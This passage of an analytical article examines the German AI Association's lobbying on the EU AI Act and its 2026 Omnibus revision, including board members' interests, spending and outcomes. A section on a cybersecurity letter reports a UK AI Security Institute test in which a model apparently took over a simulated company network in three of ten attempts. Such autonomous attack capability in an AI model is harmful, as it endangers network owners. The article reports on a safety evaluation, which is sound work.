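The proposal could still be a good one despite Rothe's interest. Public investors such as the European Investment Fund already put money into private venture funds, whose managers know more start-ups than officials do and also bring in private capital. But a committee would need members with no stake in the applicants, and Rothe's short statement did not address this.

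Rothe's proposal was consistent with his complaint, when the campus opened in 2021, that European rules were unclear. Both times he accepted that Europe would regulate AI and wanted it to do more to keep AI companies. Locher made his remarks of 2020 and March 2021 before the Commission proposed the AI Act. He had not wanted to wait for public money for the campus, but two years later Rothe was asking for public money for investment funds like theirs.

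### Criticism of start-up lobbying

In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) accused Aleph Alpha and the French company Mistral AI of helping large technology companies to weaken the Act. Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, and argued that the law should regulate only the uses of AI models. France, Germany and Italy then resisted binding rules for foundation models in the trilogue. Corporate Europe Observatory did not name the German AI Association or Merantix, but its criticism is also relevant to the association, which had published Andrulis's statement and made much the same argument.

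The group's figures show that industry had far better access to the Commission than its critics did. Of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023 before the group's first report, 84 were with companies and trade associations and 12 were with civil society groups. These figures do not measure influence. The French and German governments wanted AI industries of their own and might have taken the same position anyway. They also failed to keep duties on models out of the Act.

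The association does not appear to have replied to the group directly. It would presumably have answered with Bienert's argument that strict rules protect large companies from smaller European rivals. That argument applies better to small companies that build applications than to Mistral, which announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024 that included a €15m investment. The final Act also did not bear out the fear that European foundation models were in danger. Mistral's chief executive called it "perfectly manageable" and Andrulis said it was "fine", though both their companies had lobbied to soften it.

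### The association's turn in January 2024

The final text of the AI Act leaked on 22 January 2024, six weeks after the negotiators had reached a deal. The German AI Association welcomed the clarity the next day but warned that parts of the Act still came close to regulating a whole technology (KI Bundesverband, 2024). By then it was uncertain whether the German government would vote for the Act.

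On 26 January KI Bundesverband (2024) warned that rejecting the Act might do more damage than passing it, because the European elections and the formation of a new Commission could leave companies uncertain for months about using AI products. Those companies were the customers of many of the association's members. The association still disliked the Act's definition of AI and wanted quick corrections after adoption. Germany agreed to the text within days, and the member states' ambassadors approved it on 2 February.

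This was only a partial reversal, because the association had complained about legal uncertainty since 2018 and its members could at least plan for a law they disliked. When Parliament approved the Act in March, KI Bundesverband's *Plenarabstimmung des AI Acts im Europaparlament* (2024) called it a compromise with "acceptable elements" that could still become a "bureaucratic monster" if governments applied it badly. From then on, the association mainly demanded that every member state apply the Act in the same way. Its managing director, Daniel Abbou, repeated this demand in the association's response to the Council's final vote on 21 May (KI Bundesverband, 2024).

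### Two hearings in the Bundestag

On 15 May 2024 two committees of the German parliament held hearings on AI. The association, whose board included Rothe, sent a speaker to each. So did the German Startups Association, which chose Nicole Büttner, its deputy chair and the founder and chief executive of Merantix Momentum.

In the morning, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024), Bienert told the research committee that the long negotiations over the AI Act had held back innovation. He wanted the state to pay for data centres and open-source models as shared infrastructure, like motorways. Büttner was more cheerful, saying that founders had started 341 AI companies in Germany in 2023, two thirds more than the year before. Her figure doesn't fit well with the warnings in the 2022 survey, although ChatGPT had set off a boom and none of the Act's duties applied yet.

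The afternoon hearing was about how Germany should apply the Act. Robert Kilian, a board member and the head of the AI testing company CertifAI, set out the association's position in *Nationale Spielräume bei der Umsetzung des europäischen Gesetzes über Künstliche Intelligenz* (Kilian 2024). He recommended placing AI supervision in an existing federal authority, such as the Federal Network Agency, while specialist regulators kept their own fields. At the hearing he added that a task force should ensure that the authorities of Germany's states interpreted the Act consistently. David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law, objected that the constitution does not allow a federal AI office to share supervision with state authorities in this way. Glauner, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, went much further than the association and said the Act was not needed at all.

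Büttner welcomed the Act in principle, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024). She wanted few additional German rules, clear responsibilities for the authorities and easy access to sandboxes. She also called for AI vouchers, public subsidies that small and medium-sized companies could spend on AI projects. Merantix Momentum might have gained customers from the vouchers, depending on which suppliers qualified. The committee's chair had mentioned both of her roles when introducing her, so the members could take this into account. The parliamentary group of the Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-business party, had proposed her as an expert, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). She became the party's general secretary in May 2025.

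## Rothe as chairman and the revision of the AI Act, 2025 to 2026

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The proposal gave the German AI Association its best chance since 2023 to change the Act's text. Just over a week later, the association announced that its members had elected Rothe chairman for a term ending in 2028.

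KI Bundesverband (2025) named four other board members. Robert Kilian, who had spoken for the association in the Bundestag in 2024, is responsible for regulation and finance. He is chief legal officer of the legal-AI company Noxtua and founded a company that tests AI systems. Andreas Blattmann co-founded Black Forest Labs, which trains foundation models for image generation. Philipp Müller runs the computer-vision company Signatrix, and Annika von Mutius co-founded Empion, a human-resources technology company.

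Some of them have a direct stake in the Act. The Act lists employment as a high-risk area, so Empion could have high-risk duties, depending on what its software does. Vara, which Merantix started, will have such duties from August 2028.

### The opening to industry

At the meeting that elected Rothe, members also changed the association's rules to admit companies in other industries that have their own AI teams. Such a company needs an AI department with at least ten full-time employees, according to KI Bundesverband's *Nach Satzungsreform* (2026). The first 15 joined in June 2026, including the engine maker DEUTZ, the retailer Tchibo and the IT company CANCOM.

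The association then had more than 650 members, up from around 450 in early 2024. It sometimes calls all of them companies, but 66 of the 635 members it had on 31 May 2026 were individuals, according to Lobbyregister's *Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V* (2026), the association's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register.

Rothe described the reform as a bridge between German industry and the country's most innovative AI companies, but the two groups don't always want the same thing. In March 2026 the association called for a ban on large customers using contracts to push AI Act duties onto small suppliers. Three months later it was admitting the kind of company the ban would restrict, so it may find the demand harder to repeat. Merantix could gain clients from the reform, because Merantix Momentum builds AI systems for established companies.

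### How much the association spends

The association reported spending €70,001 to €80,000 on lobbying in 2025 and devoting the equivalent of one full-time post to it. Its membership fees came to €180,001 to €190,000, or about €300 per member.

These figures leave out a non-profit academy that the association owns and that lobbies for it without payment. Lobbyregister's *Akademie für künstliche Intelligenz AKI gGmbH* (2026) gives the same spending bracket and number of full-time posts, one. If the two entries cover separate work, the total is €140,000 to €160,000 and two posts. The register doesn't show whether they do, but the managing director, Daniel Abbou, is the only lobbyist listed in both, so at least some of the work is probably separate. Either way, the operation is small for a group that lobbies in both Berlin and Brussels.

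The academy has far more money than it budgets for lobbying. In 2025 it received at least €1.6m in public grants for projects rather than lobbying, more than eight times the association's fee income. Almost €1m of this was for AI Village, an innovation campus supported by a programme for coal regions, and several smaller grants were for work on European language models. REWE Digital, Kühne & Nagel and Claas each paid more than a tenth of the academy's membership fees, so large companies were supporting the association's work before the first of them joined it.

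### What the association wanted from the Omnibus

In its *Statement of the German AI Association on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 13 March, KI Bundesverband broadly welcomed the Commission's proposal but wanted a different timetable. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, and the technical standards for meeting them were not ready. The Commission proposed that the compliance period begin only once it had decided that enough support was available. Companies would then have had six months to comply for uses listed in Annex III and twelve for regulated products under Annex I.

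The association objected that nobody could plan around a decision whose timing the Commission controlled. It wanted fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. But it also wanted these dates to move automatically if the standards were late, so a start-up in 2026 still could not have been sure when its duties would begin.

The association supported the Commission's plan to extend relief for small companies to "small mid-caps", which have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized company but have fewer than 750 employees. Without this, a growing company could suddenly lose its simpler paperwork after a single funding round or a burst of hiring. The association also wanted to end companies' duty to register systems they had judged not to be high-risk.

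The association's position on AI literacy was confused. The Act required companies to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, and the Commission proposed to replace this duty with a task for governments. In the summary of its paper, the association opposed deleting the duty. Later in the paper it counted the Commission's change among its own successes and praised the move to a "voluntary approach", then again opposed removing the duty completely.

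The paper's evidence for the burden on companies is thin. The association presents as representative a mid-sized industrial AI company that had spent "enormous resources" on compliance and a legal-technology company that faced about a thousand pages of rules. Both examples come from *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a study by Kilian, Philipp Hacker and a third author that draws on 15 interviews. So few interviews can identify problems that companies face, but not how common they are. The association also appeals to "independent empirical research" on AI literacy without naming any, and that study, which its own board member co-wrote, is the only one it cites.

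It also cites the Commission's forecast that companies would save up to €5bn by 2029. That estimate appears to cover the Commission's whole digital package, which included changes to data protection and cybersecurity law, so the savings from the AI changes alone would be smaller.

### The case against delay and deregulation

Delay harms the people the Act is meant to protect. Job applicants rejected by a CV-ranking system will get the protection of the high-risk rules 16 months later than planned. For some systems the wait will be longer, because the Act exempts those already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a CV-ranking system in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk duties. Under the old date, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Many companies redesign their software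 often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, but it rewards them for selling early and changing little. Delay is also unfair to companies that prepared on time and paid for work their competitors can now put off.

But enforcing the duties without standards would have been hardest on small companies, which can't afford lawyers to interpret general legal requirements. National authorities were also behind schedule. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Omnibus, gives both reasons for the delay, and together they make a good case for some postponement.

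The association's case against registration was weaker. A company whose system is used in a field on the high-risk list can avoid the main duties by deciding that the system poses no significant risk. The association argued that registering such systems was pointless because authorities could ask for the company's written assessment, but an authority can't ask about a system it doesn't know exists. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee also opposed abolishing registration.

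### What became law

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

| Association's demand | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting dates for high-risk duties | Start depends on a Commission decision | Fixed, on the dates the association wanted |
| Automatic postponement if standards are late | None | None |
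| Relief for small mid-caps | Included | Included |
| Ban on pushing duties onto small suppliers | None | None in the article on supply chains |
| No registration of systems judged not high-risk | Included | Registration kept, with less information required |
| Keep and clarify the AI literacy duty | Remove it | Kept in a weaker form |
| Allow use of sensitive data to check for bias where "necessary" | Included | Only where "strictly necessary" |
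| Presume that a product complies if it has passed through a regulatory sandbox | None | None |
| Keep AI in regulated products directly under the Act | No change | Machinery moved out, other products kept |
| Drop the computing threshold for the most powerful models | No change | No change |

The association got the dates and the relief for mid-cap companies that it wanted, and most of what it sought on AI literacy and regulated products. It lost on the other six points.

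Its successes are weak evidence of influence. The Commission's original proposal included relief for mid-caps, and both the Council and Parliament rejected the conditional starting date, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's account of where each change came from. Both institutions set out their positions in March 2026, the same month the association's paper came out. The association may have made the same points to them earlier, but the paper itself probably came too late to matter much.

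The mid-cap relief substantially lowers the maximum fine for the companies it covers. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, a large company can be fined up to €15m or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap, the limit is now the lower of the two. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100m therefore faces a maximum of €3m instead of €15m.

The legislators gave small companies a different kind of help with supply chains. A company that supplies an AI model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the system's provider. This could help a start-up that builds on a large developer's model, the position Sina Youn of super.ai had complained about in 2023. It is less helpful to a small supplier, because a powerful customer can still demand more in the contract.

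In 2023 the association wanted the AI Act to leave out products that other EU laws already covered. By 2026 Parliament was proposing something close to this, with AI requirements written into each product's own law, and the association opposed it. It argued that a company selling into several industries would face a different interpretation of the same requirements in each. This is a sensible argument, and the association's earlier position had not taken it into account. Companies that test AI systems, like the one Kilian founded, could also gain from a common set of requirements. In the end the legislators moved the AI requirements into the product's own law only for machinery.

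The association called the Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations for "systemic risk" obsolete, because developers can now achieve the same capabilities with much less computing. It wanted regulators to rely on a broader list of criteria, including what a model can do. The criticism of the threshold is fair, but the Act already lets the Commission use those criteria to designate models below it as posing systemic risk. Abolishing the threshold would mainly have removed the presumption that models above it pose such a risk, so the Commission would have had to make the case for each one.

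Companies still have to do most of the work that the Act originally required. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* advises clients that the later deadlines do not "materially reduce the work required". The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the high-risk rules are too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only given itself more time. The legislators also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

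### German supervision and a European company form

The association wants Germany's law on applying the AI Act to give the authorities clear responsibilities and not to add a second approval procedure on top of existing ones. This continues Kilian's 2024 argument that an existing federal authority should have the main role.

Under Rothe the association also supports "EU Inc.", the Commission's plan for a single European company form. The association wants the same company-law rules throughout the EU, without extra paperwork for small companies. A common form would make it easier for start-ups to expand abroad and for funds to invest in several countries on similar terms. Merantix would benefit, since half of its €103m fund is for direct investments in European companies.

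### The letter on AI and cybersecurity

On 7 May 2026 Rothe, Abbou and the two heads of the association's cybersecurity group, Eduard Singer and Mirko Knaak, signed *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a letter about attacks using AI. They sent it to members of the Bundestag, the chancellery and nine federal ministries. The letter responded to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's model Mythos attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to take over the network completely, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The signatories warned that Europe had no access to such models and no reliable knowledge of their abilities.

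They made four demands:

- European AI systems for detecting, analysing and stopping attacks
- the inclusion of AI models in German and European cybersecurity planning, both as targets and as weapons
- a national task force of experts from companies, universities and security agencies
- public research money for red-teaming, in which researchers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses

The signatories complained about the lack of access to the best American models but did not ask the government to negotiate for it. Negotiating access could help defenders much sooner than building European systems to match those models, which would take years. In the lobby register, the association lists the letter under a demand for a national AI safety institute, which the letter does not mention.

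The letter is about criminals and governments using AI, not about AI systems escaping human control. Rothe did not mention loss of control in his statements on his election and on the new members, and the association's Omnibus paper discusses systemic risk only in terms of which models the rules should cover. None of these documents quotes Locher, and both founders' views on superintelligence and catastrophic risk are unclear from them.

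### Can Europe win by applying AI?

Rothe's main economic argument as chairman is that Germany should use AI throughout its existing industries. In June 2026 he called this the key to a strong economy and described the association's fifteen new members as proof, although their joining proves only that they are interested. He and Locher have also invested in the idea through the €103m fund, since most of its companies will apply AI in established industries.

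Falling prices would support their view. If the price of a given level of AI performance fell tenfold in a year, the annual computing bill for a factory's AI system would drop from €1m to €100,000 with no loss of performance. Neither the factory nor a start-up selling to it would need to own a leading model to benefit. But their competitors in China and the United States would get the same price cut. A European company gains a lasting advantage only if it has something those competitors lack, such as unusual data, close ties to customers or a product that regulators have already approved. Vara has all three in German breast-cancer screening.

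A company that applies AI in one field could also lose its advantage if general models learned to do the same specialised work. Cambrium, Merantix's protein-design company, would have to get more of its value from its laboratory data, production and customers if anyone could buy good designs cheaply from the developer of a general model.

Companies that only apply AI also depend on whoever supplies the model. A foreign developer can raise its prices, withdraw a model or keep its best one from European customers, which the signatories of the cybersecurity letter said had happened with Mythos. A logistics company can usually switch to another supplier or run a slightly weaker model on its own computers. Using a slightly weaker model is more serious in cyber defence, because attackers may have the best one.

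The association promotes foundation models as well as applications. It wants German-made models in the "Deutschland-Stack", the federal government's planned common technology platform, and its academy received a federal grant in 2025 to lead a consortium called EU-SAI/soofi. Blattmann's company trains such models. Supporting both is reasonable, since a European model could protect companies against losing access to foreign ones even if it were not the world's best. But training competitive models costs far more than the €1m to €3m that Merantix invests in a typical start-up, so this part of the association's plan depends on governments or much larger investors.
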